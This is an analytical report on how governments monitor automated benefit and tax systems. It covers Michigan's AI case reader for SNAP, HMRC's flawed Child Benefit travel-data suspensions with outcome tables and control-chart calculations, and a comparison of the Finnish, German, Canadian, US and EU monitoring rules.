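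Access is hard to judge from enrolment totals. In Michigan, SNAP enrolment fell by more than 167,000 people, or nearly 12 per cent, between June 2025 and August 2026. *More than 167,000 Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (Detroit Free Press, 2026) reports that policy experts attribute much of the fall to new work requirements and paperwork. Some people who left will have stopped qualifying under the new rules, so the fall does not prove that the state wrongly removed anyone.

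Denials fell over the same period, from 290,252 in 2024 to 259,311 in 2025 (McClallen, 2026, *State denied nearly 260,000 SNAP applications in Michigan last year*). But fewer people may have applied, and the count leaves out people who lost benefits they already had, so the state also needs to track denials per application and closures per renewal. In 2025 it denied 82,547 applications because the applicant had missed an interview. Staff could check a sample of those against telephone records to see whether the agency had called.

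Another useful indicator is the share of households that the state approves again within, say, 90 days of ending their benefits. Many of these households probably qualified all along. If this share rises while the payment error rate falls, the agency may be reducing errors by cutting off eligible households.

### AI case readers

Several states are now buying AI systems that look for errors before a payment goes out. Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), uses AI and fixed rules to flag inconsistencies in a case before approval. A spokesperson told Michigan Advance that it runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and that staff remain responsible for every decision (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*).

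In March 2026 David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports his claim that the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of these cases, or about $100 per case. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) attributes the same sum to all 17,500 cases, which would be about $9 per case. Both figures cover potential errors, and Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

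The tool's $150,000 is also a small sum. If $300 million is a tenth of Michigan's benefits, the state pays out about $3 billion a year, and its error rate implies roughly $74 million of errors every three months. The $150,000 is about 0.2 per cent of that. This comparison slightly understates what the tool could save, because it had checked only some of the cases and a correction can keep saving money until the next renewal.

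In July, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked the department for evidence that the tool works. The group wanted to know whether MiCARA makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with people whose first language is not English. These questions are reasonable given Michigan's earlier experience with MiDAS.

Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that gives each case a risk score. Blake reports SAS's claim that the system helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and the state's statement that it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. Neither claim comes from an independent test, and the published figure does not include underpayments. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning. In late November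 2026, Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) still described such systems as untested.

States already have the data for a basic test of the AI reader, because reviewers establish the correct benefit in hundreds or thousands of each state's cases every year. Staff could run the reader on those files as they stood before the review, provided nobody had used them to develop the tool. If 153 of 1,020 cases contained errors and the reader flagged 100 cases, 70 of them correctly, its precision would be 70 per cent and its recall 46 per cent. Staff could also split the results by language and household type, although the smaller groups would need several years of data.

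Recall will probably be limited however good the model is. Workshop participants said that AI can spot conflicts between interview notes and documents, but that many errors come to light only through information outside the file. For example, a reviewer who interviews the household might discover a second job that the file doesn't mention.

Staff should also record whether the benefit rose, fell or stayed the same after each flag, whether the payment was late, and whether the household lost its benefits because it did not answer a request for more proof. If flags lead almost entirely to cuts while the random sample keeps finding underpayments, the tool is missing underpayments. The same test should include denied applications from the negative sample, because a tool that checks only cases headed for approval will never flag a wrongful denial.

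## United Kingdom: Child Benefit suspensions based on travel data

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, tested a new fraud check on a random sample of families before using it widely, as US states could do with their AI case readers. The test went well, but HMRC then changed the check in three ways, one of them by accident. Between August and October 2025, the agency suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants, most of whom turned out to be entitled to the money.

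HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026–27, a claimant gets £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents do not have to confirm that they still qualify until the child turns 16, so HMRC can keep paying them for years after they move abroad. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million because of fraud and error in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of spending on the benefit. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives the fullest account of HMRC's attempt to reduce these overpayments.

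### The match and the pilot

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines submit before departure. HMRC sends it each claimant's name, date of birth, address and National Insurance number. The Home Office searches its travel records for each claimant and returns the names of those who seem to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

These records can be wrong about who left and who came back. They list people who intended to travel, so a passenger who cancels at the last minute can appear to have flown out and never returned. The pilot used only flight data, which also missed the return of people who flew out and came home by ferry or train. The Home Office told HMRC that it could not determine residence from the travel data alone and should treat a match as a starting point for further enquiries.

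The law that allowed the two departments to share the data required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches, about 2 per cent. Staff removed 79 of these, for example because the claimant had died or was working abroad for the Crown. They then checked the rest against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. A person still earning wages from a British job after supposedly leaving had probably not emigrated. The check took some judgement, since a company director or someone with an international employer can have a PAYE record while living abroad.

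The PAYE check removed another 527 people. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656, asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK, and found 61 per cent ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC estimated that wider use would save £366 million over five years, with a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3.

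### Three changes after the pilot

The pilot had only 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC planned to expand the work with staff experienced in checking tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It considered the PAYE check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, the people running the exercise moved the check to the end of the process, after HMRC had suspended the payment.

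HMRC could have estimated the effect from its own pilot, in which the PAYE check removed 13 per cent of the matches that staff investigated. At that rate, about 3,000 of the 23,794 people would lose their payments even though HMRC already held evidence that they worked in Britain, but the actual number was 5,327.

The workshop also approved a longer form for anyone whose flight had gone to the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The new form had 73 questions on 14 pages, compared with 14 questions in the pilot, because HMRC had found that it needed more information about people whose rights depended on the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. HMRC sent the form to every claimant who had flown to one of these countries, including British citizens back from a holiday. It had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists.

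The third change was unplanned. In the pilot, the Home Office searched for absences during the previous 12 months, but in the full exercise it searched the previous five years. HMRC discovered this only after the suspensions had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so nothing looked unusual. It is unclear why the longer search did not produce a higher rate.

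The longer search picked up old trips, including some from before the child was born. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes two women who lost their payments over flights they never took. One was in hospital with sepsis when her family was due to fly to Portugal in October 2023. The other had a work trip to Mexico postponed in March 2024. Both dates were more than 12 months before the exercise began. The first woman told HMRC that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, so the PAYE check would probably have cleared her. The second was self-employed and so not covered by PAYE.

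Staff could have found this change with a simple count of the matches that broke the pilot's rules. Under those rules, no match should have relied on an absence that ended more than a year earlier or before the child's birth. Even one such match would have been enough reason to stop and investigate.

By August, HMRC was relying on a success rate from a process it no longer used. No single senior official was responsible for the exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing did not know about the changes. Its rules did not require HMRC to report changes made after the pilot, although the board told the National Audit Office it would expect to hear about major ones.

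### What the staff decided

HMRC says its staff decided whether to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims, without using automated decision-making. It says an employee made each suspension manually, using guidance and considering circumstances such as a request for more time.

Even so, the employee may have had little to decide. The data match determined which cases staff saw, and standard procedure was to suspend the payment as soon as they opened an enquiry. The checks that staff still made beforehand removed only 5 per cent of the 40,537 matches in the full exercise. The temporary staff no longer made the check most likely to expose a wrong match. This resembles the Michigan fraud cases in which staff followed the same logic trees as the software.

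HMRC could test its position by counting how often an employee looked at a match and, for a reason outside the standard list, chose not to suspend the payment.

### How many eligible people lost payments

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by the number of matches HMRC investigated, including those the PAYE check removed. This avoids giving the pilot a better result merely because it removed those people earlier. The figures are from April 2026.

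| Outcome | Pilot | Full exercise, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Eligible or removed by the PAYE check | 1,938 (46%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The share of investigated claimants whose payments HMRC suspended unnecessarily rose from 34 per cent in the pilot to 59 per cent in 2025. This difference is larger than the gap between 46 and 59 per cent because the 527 people removed in the pilot never missed a payment, while in 2025 HMRC suspended everyone first. In a press release, the National Audit Office says that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning, but this figure seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the PAYE check cleared later.

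Moving the PAYE check explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Excluding those cases, HMRC found 61 per cent of people ineligible in the pilot and 49 per cent in 2025. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. This probably did clear some people who would have failed a stricter test. The five-year search may also have contributed by bringing in people who had gone abroad and returned.

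The 9,010 claimants counted as "confirmed ineligible" may also include people who still lived in Britain but never received the letter or could not assemble the evidence, because HMRC ended the claim if a claimant did not reply. Reviewing a random sample of the claims that ended without a reply would show how common this was.

Northern Ireland had by far the worst results. Residents can fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the land border, leaving no record of a return flight to the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people there and found 744 of them, or 90 per cent, eligible. If Northern Ireland accounted for the same share of matches in the pilot, it would have had about 145 cases, enough to reveal the problem if anyone had separated the results by region.

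### Misleading early results

HMRC's figures to the end of December 2025 made its Child Benefit suspensions look less accurate than they were. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that HMRC had found more than 17,000 people eligible and only 1,019 ineligible. The first number wrongly included cases that HMRC had screened out without opening an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later gave corrected monthly figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

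| End of month | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

Even the corrected December figure was misleading, because the eligible cases closed first. People who lived in Britain had good reason to reply quickly, and HMRC cleared thousands of them automatically. Someone who had emigrated might never reply, and their case stayed open until the deadline passed. The ineligible share has fallen slightly since February as people have successfully asked HMRC to reconsider.

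HMRC's own forecast was also wrong. In mid-November, it still predicted that about 64 per cent of cases would prove ineligible, according to an internal report obtained by The Detail. But 12,000 cases, about half the total, were still open that month, so little evidence supported either the 8 per cent or the 64 per cent figure. A dashboard should show the number of open cases beside any such percentage.

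### A control chart of claimants' calls

The National Audit Office published weekly counts of claimants' calls and of active enquiries, but no control limits. The limits below were calculated for this report using the formula for rates given earlier, with calls per active enquiry as the indicator.

The baseline covers the six weeks that began on Mondays from 11 August to 15 September. It leaves out the first two weeks, when HMRC had barely started sending letters and took 15 calls. In the baseline weeks, HMRC took 621 calls and the weekly counts of active enquiries added up to 9,630, which gives 6.4 calls per 100 active enquiries. The week of 29 September had 8,668 active enquiries, so its upper limit is 0.0645 + 3√(0.0645/8,668) calls per enquiry, or about 7.3 per 100.

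| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls per 100 active | Simple upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
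| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16.0 | 7.0 |

The rate in the week of 29 September was 13.0, far above the limit. But the simple limit also gave false alarms in the weeks of 11 and 18 August, and the rate for the week of 15 September was below the lower limit of 5.1. Half of the baseline weeks were therefore outside limits calculated from those same weeks. The calls were probably not independent, since HMRC sent letters in batches and one worried parent may call several times. Staff who had investigated two false alarms in August might not have taken the alarm for 29 September seriously.

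A second method bases the limits on how much the rate normally changes from one week to the next. The average of the six weekly rates is 7.1, and the average change between neighbouring weeks is about 2.4 points. Statisticians multiply that change by 2.66 to get the equivalent of three standard deviations, then add the result to the average, which gives an upper limit of 13.4. The rate first passes this limit in the week of 27 October, when HMRC was already ending the exercise.

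Staff can get an earlier warning by also triggering an alert when two successive weeks are more than two standard deviations above the average. That threshold is 11.3, and the weeks of 29 September and 6 October both exceeded it, so the rule would have triggered an alert on Monday 13 October. HMRC opened 10,582 more enquiries from that day on. About 370 did not involve an immediate suspension, leaving roughly 10,200 that did. If HMRC had stopped suspending payments that day, and 59 per cent of those claimants were eligible, about 6,000 eligible families would have kept their payments.

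This result benefits from hindsight, because the baseline was easy to choose once the later weeks were known. Six weeks is also a very short baseline.

The delay between letters and calls is a more serious problem. Claimants can't call about a letter until it arrives, and they probably call most in the first few weeks. When HMRC increased new enquiries from 268 to 1,438 in mid-September, the active cases included many more people with recent letters. Calls per active enquiry would have dipped and then risen even if each person was as likely to call as before. Dividing each week's calls by the previous week's new enquiries gives 45 calls per 100 enquiries for 29 September, within the baseline range of 20 to 62. The expansion itself may therefore explain part of the apparent jump. Staff could find out by grouping claimants by letter date and counting how many called within, say, 14 days.

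The chart would also have gained HMRC very little time. In *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a Treasury minister told Parliament that HMRC noticed in mid-October the effect of removing the PAYE check. The two-week rule would have produced an alert only days earlier. HMRC then opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, the most of any week, so acting faster on the discovery would have spared more families than a better chart.

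A control chart based on the August weeks also cannot reveal a fault that was already present in August. HMRC needed to compare the new process with the pilot. Before contacting anyone, staff removed 14 per cent of matches in the pilot but only 5 per cent in 2025. HMRC could have seen this difference before sending the first letter.

HMRC had another opportunity in September, when it had opened only 1,999 enquiries by the 14th and closed about 240. If 22 per cent of these early cases involved people with British jobs, as in the whole group, a random sample of 59 would have included about 13 such people. An experienced member of staff could have looked up all 59 in PAYE before the expansion, which led to nearly 21,800 more suspensions.

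### Measures that diluted the problem

HMRC had regular figures. Tomlinson said teams shared weekly management information and feedback, and the National Audit Office lists counts of compliant and non-compliant claims, losses prevented, and calls. HMRC had expected more calls as the exercise grew, so it already had an explanation when the number of calls rose.

It also looked at complaints, which did not increase. But it counted all Child Benefit complaints together, so a large rise in complaints about the travel data could have barely changed the total, as with the doubled "no reply" notices in the earlier example. Complaints may also come late, since a parent with a month to find bank statements and medical records will probably do that before complaining.

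The same dilution affected HMRC's assessment of the risk. Before the exercise, HMRC estimated that the checks would affect less than 1 per cent of Child Benefit recipients and give eligible ones a little extra paperwork. The percentage was right, since 23,794 is about a third of 1 per cent of 6.9 million. But it would have been just as small if all of those people had been eligible. HMRC needed to know what share of suspended claimants were eligible, and how long each went without money.

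HMRC did not measure claimants' experience, and its records made this hard to do afterwards. It could not say how many people had received the 73-question form, although it believes the majority did. Nor could it calculate the average time it took to reinstate a payment. According to Tomlinson, in January 2026 it still could not fully separate people cleared by the PAYE check from those who had sent evidence. HMRC could have answered all three questions with a decision log that recorded the letter version, the suspension and reinstatement dates, and a reason code for clearing each case.

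The figure for losses prevented could only encourage managers to continue the suspensions, because it counts the savings from stopping ineligible claims but subtracts nothing for the weeks when eligible parents were not paid.

### The pause and the reinstatements

HMRC paused new enquiries at the end of October. This spared many people, because about 14,700 matches were still waiting and HMRC deferred them to the next stage.

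HMRC also trained the temporary staff to carry out a simplified PAYE check on the open cases. By mid-November, it had reinstated 5,327 payments as a result, without requiring the claimants to prove anything. The simplified check was less rigorous than the original and tended to favour the claimant, so a few of these people may have been ineligible. Staffing need not have prevented an earlier check, since HMRC taught the same staff a usable version within weeks.

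Other claimants could now confirm their eligibility by phone, and HMRC gave everyone four more weeks to reply. It apologised and paid arrears to those it found eligible. HMRC had settled 76 per cent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December. About 1,000 eligible families were still waiting going into the new year. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children loses about £180 for every four weeks of suspension.

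HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cites the low figure and the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. This evidence is weak, because people who had already spent weeks proving that they lived in Britain might not want to gather more proof to claim compensation.

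### Restarting under "hypercare"

HMRC restarted enquiries in March 2026 with a period of low volume and close checking that it called "hypercare". It opened no more than 50 enquiries a week, compared with 5,240 at the peak. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the letters.

HMRC also now gives people a month to reply before it suspends payments, then another month before it decides whether to end the claim. It again does the PAYE check first. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and HMRC removes cases in which the child was born after the absence. The first form has 15 questions, and claimants must supply two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC initially left out everyone in Northern Ireland. In April it brought back those who had travelled somewhere other than Ireland,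 after finding that their ineligibility rate was similar to that in the rest of the UK.

At 50 a week, HMRC would have opened about 300 enquiries by mid-April. That is enough to distinguish the pilot's 54 per cent ineligible from the 38 per cent in 2025, since a share based on 300 cases typically varies by about three percentage points by chance. But a case could stay open for about two months if the claimant ignored both letters, so even some from the first week might not close until May. HMRC doubled the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April, when the final outcomes were still too incomplete to justify the increase, although the quality checks and phone calls may have done so.

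HMRC then expanded much faster. Marks reported almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July, whereas 100 a week would have produced only about 1,800. HMRC had by then closed about 650 of the new cases, or one in six. It was repeating its mistake of September 2025 by expanding before most outcomes were known, though this is less dangerous now that people keep their payments while they reply.

Almost half of the 650 closed cases were ineligible. Marks contrasts this with 39 per cent in the first exercise, in 2025, but the new figure excludes people whom the PAYE check removed at the start. Excluding such people from the 2025 figure raises it to about half too. The new process contacts and suspends fewer eligible families, an important improvement, but these early results do not show that it is better at identifying ineligible claimants among those who remain after the check.

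HMRC estimates that the 2025 exercise saved £60 million, compared with the roughly £128 million it originally expected in the first year. In June 2026 it still expected the five-year savings to be broadly in line with its original estimate of about £350 million, but by September it expected them to be lower. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) reports that Child Benefit fraud and error was again one of the reasons the government's chief auditor qualified HMRC's accounts for 2025–26.

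The Treasury Committee had already called HMRC's approach cavalier in November 2025. Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, then opened an inquiry into how government can manage the risks of trying new methods against fraud. Its *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) invited written evidence until 3 July. After the National Audit Office reported, the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, praised HMRC for piloting the idea but cautioned about the expansion, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*.

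HMRC now proposes to lengthen the search period to recover some of the lost savings. It says it would exclude absences from before the Child Benefit award and avoid investigating people again for the same risk. HMRC already has thousands of closed cases from the accidental five-year search. By sorting these by supposed departure date, it could see how the share of eligible people changes as the trips get older, and choose a cut-off before sending any more letters.

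## What the law requires agencies to monitor

No rule required HMRC to report the changes it made to its Child Benefit check after the pilot. Some other governments have set out what an agency must check once its software is in use. Finland's rules for automated administrative decisions are in *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023). Section 88(5) of Germany's tax code, which parliament reformed in 2016, governs the software that selects tax returns for checking. Canada's federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The White House budget director's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets duties for US federal agencies that use AI in important decisions. The European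 Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for the suppliers of high-risk AI systems ("providers") and the bodies that use them ("deployers").

| Rules | Systems covered | What to check | Who checks | After a finding | If the agency does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Fully automated decisions using rules that people wrote | Quality and correctness of decisions | A named person | Correct the fault promptly and record its effects | Staff can face criminal liability for breach of official duty |
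| Germany | Software that selects tax returns for checking | A random selection of returns, and whether the system meets its aims | Tax officials | Not specified | No penalty in the provision |
| Canada | Software that makes or assists federal administrative decisions | Outcomes, including whether they comply with the law | The senior official responsible for the programme | Update the impact assessment if the system changes | Measures within government |
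| United States | AI that is a principal basis for important federal decisions | Harm to performance, security and rights | The agency, with its chief AI officer overseeing compliance | Reduce the risk, or stop using the AI | Stop using the AI, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| EU | High-risk AI, including AI that assesses eligibility for benefits | How the system works in use | Deployer and provider | Suspend use and tell the provider and regulator | Fines, though each country decides whether public bodies pay them |

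The Finnish, German and EU rules are laws. The Canadian and American ones are instructions from central government to its own agencies, and M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public. The Canadian row follows the 2024 text, but according to the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to publish a revision in late spring 2025.

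### Rule-based systems outside the AI laws

M-25-21 excludes from its definition of AI "systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and the preamble to the AI Act makes a similar exception. Many benefit systems follow only such rules, including several that failed badly. The table below gives our reading of whether each definition would cover a system from the earlier cases if that system ran where the definition applies. No court has tested these readings.

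| System | US and EU definitions of AI | Finland | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings by software alone | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Michigan fraud findings with staff involvement | Outside | Probably outside | Covered |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Outside | Covered where software alone decided | Covered |
| Medicaid renewals checked by household | Outside | Covered where software alone decided | Covered |
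| HMRC's travel data match | Probably outside | Outside | Probably covered |
| Allegheny County's risk score | Covered | Outside | Covered |

The actual American systems in the table would also fall outside M-25-21 because states and counties run them, and the memorandum applies only to federal agencies. A Finnish agency could not lawfully have automated Michigan's fraud findings, because Finland's Administrative Procedure Act requires people to decide cases that need individual judgement, such as whether someone meant to deceive.

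Agencies need to monitor rule-based systems as well as statistical models, because people who understand their software can still be wrong about the law or the facts. There is a reasonable argument for leaving rule-based systems out, since anyone who can read a rule can work out what it will do, whereas a statistical model may behave unexpectedly and lose accuracy as conditions change. But the rules behind several of these failures were easy to read. Robodebt's averaging was simple division, and the Medicaid software in Illinois checked households exactly as officials intended.

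Many systems combine AI with rules-based software, but M-25-21 applies only to the functions that use or rely on AI. For example, an agency might use AI to read payslips and a rules engine to calculate benefits from them. If the AI's output is a principal basis for the decisions, the agency has to monitor the AI. That duty might not cover a wrong income limit in the rules engine, even though the error would harm the same people.

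Finland's law on automated decisions applies only when software settles the case, and only when it follows rules that a person wrote in advance. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, pointed out both limits while the bill was before parliament. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) explains on its website that preparing a draft decision for an officer does not count as automated decision-making under the law.

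Therefore, if a Finnish benefits agency used simple rules to draft decisions for officials to approve, neither the Finnish law nor the AI Act would require it to monitor the results. Officials would still have to apply the law correctly in each case, but that may not be enough to prevent errors, since Michigan reversed many fraud findings that staff had helped make.

Canada's directive avoids both problems by covering software that either replaces or assists an official's judgement, whatever technique it uses. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* likewise covers AI "or other automated systems" in administrative decisions. The directive binds only federal departments, so it doesn't apply to provincial welfare systems. It also excludes AI that supports policy decisions, although the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*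 suggests that departments consider following it voluntarily for those uses.

### What agencies have to measure

None of the five sets of rules specifies what error rate should lead to an investigation or how many cases staff must re-examine. US food assistance regulations do set a minimum sample size for each state, and Congress listed the renewal figures that states had to report during the Medicaid unwinding.

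Finnish agencies must monitor the quality of automated decisions and whether their content is correct. An agency could do this with a proper random-sample review or with a quick look at a few files. Finnish Customs uses risk criteria and random checks to select some cases for staff to handle, even though it could automate them. Customs can learn how often the software is normally wrong only from the randomly selected cases, so it would need to keep them separate from those selected by risk.

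The Canadian directive requires departments to test a system's data and model before launch, then monitor its outcomes on a schedule. This monitoring must verify that the system complies with the programme's legislation. A department that did this seriously might catch an error like Robodebt's, where the arithmetic was correct but the debt had no legal basis. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that departments must also review their impact assessment regularly and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The assessment gives each project an impact level, and from level 2 upwards the department must publish a peer review, or a plain-language summary of one, before the system goes into production.

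M-25-21 requires testing and periodic human review "where feasible". This monitoring is meant to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the AI after launch, and changes in its data or the way people use it. HMRC's accidental five-year search showed why these are worth looking for. But an agency might satisfy the requirement by testing once a year whether its model still predicts as well as before, and that test would not reveal that letters were going to the wrong addresses.

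Small pilots are exempt from the required practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, but the agency must still follow those practices where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to try out a system, but the system an agency expands may differ from the one it piloted, as happened at HMRC.

Under the AI Act, the deployer, here the agency, monitors the system in use according to the provider's instructions, and the provider collects and analyses performance data for as long as the system operates. If several agencies buy the same product, the provider could notice a fault that affects all of them. However, the agencies hold the appeal results and the records of corrected payments. Unless they share these, the provider may know that the software ran without crashing but not whether its decisions were correct.

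### What must follow a finding

Under Finnish law, an agency that finds a fault that could affect decisions must correct it without delay and record the fault, its consequences and the measures taken. The agency must also name someone responsible for quality control and for dealing with errors. It doesn't have to publish the error records, but it must issue a public decision, with contact details, before an automated procedure starts. It must also explain on its website why it uses the procedure and what matters for people's rights. *Betänkande FvUB 39/2022 rd*, a Finnish parliamentary committee report on the reform, adds that agencies must tell people when software has decided their case.

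The agency must be able to show, for at least five years after each decision, which rules the software applied and at which stages a person took part. Such records would have helped the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which could not establish when the faults in its disability calculator began. The monitoring provision leaves correcting past decisions to other laws, but an agency with these records can at least find the affected cases.

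Under M-25-21, an agency must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", and must stop if it can't reduce the risk properly. The agency decides what level is appropriate. It must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Under the AI Act, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Deciding whether a rise in wrongful refusals meets that test could take time, and people would keep losing benefits in the meantime.

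### The American deadline and the European delay

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following M-25-21's minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI, and they had to stop any use that did not comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies later that month and reported what it learned in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

VA had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 high-impact uses in operation. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which made them exempt. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed it was still developing the monitoring procedures and had not completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice,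 Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories.

An agency can also avoid the duties by deciding that a use is not high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding continued eligibility for benefits, detecting fraud or imposing benefit penalties. The agency can rebut this presumption in writing to its own chief AI officer. The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. These changes may well have been right, since staff can use an office assistant without basing decisions on it. The Labor Department listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents.

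A chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department classified that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. He said agencies had been preparing since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued similar requirements.

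FedScoop's findings show which agencies had completed the documents, but not whether any agency's monitoring had found a fault. A completed "monitoring" field could describe a weekly sample of decisions or a meeting twice a year. Some of the systems that most need checking will never appear in these inventories. For example, M-25-21 does not apply to VA's disability calculator if the calculator uses only human-written rules.

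The equivalent EU duties have not started. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them shortly before then. Duties for AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the systems' design changed significantly before then. An agency could therefore delay compliance for several years by keeping an old system without significantly changing its design.

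### Germany's random checks

Germany's tax code has had binding monitoring requirements long enough to show how they work in practice. Tax offices use software to check each return for signs of risk. If it finds none, the office can issue the tax assessment without an official reading the return. If it finds some, officials normally deal only with the points it flags. To test the software, the law requires officials to check a sufficient number of randomly selected returns in full. The authorities must also regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

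The federal states choose 2 per cent of income tax returns at random. Rhineland-Palatinate chose 3 per cent until the 2018 tax year, when it reduced its share to match the other states. Its tax offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2 per cent is about 26,000. If the software missed errors in 1 per cent of all returns, thorough checks of the sample would find about 260 returns with missed errors, easily enough to estimate how common such returns were.

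But *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's audit office, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, found that officials had checked the random cases no more thoroughly than the rest. The auditors re-examined 488 of them and found defects in 293, or 60 per cent. Officials had made further enquiries in only one case in five. They often did not make simple checks, such as how far a taxpayer lived from work, even when the figure on the return looked doubtful.

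The 60 per cent includes every case where officials had not established the facts well enough, whether or not the tax was wrong, so it is not the share of taxpayers who received a wrong bill. The auditors found that the offices had undercharged about €184,000 in tax and overcharged about €9,000.

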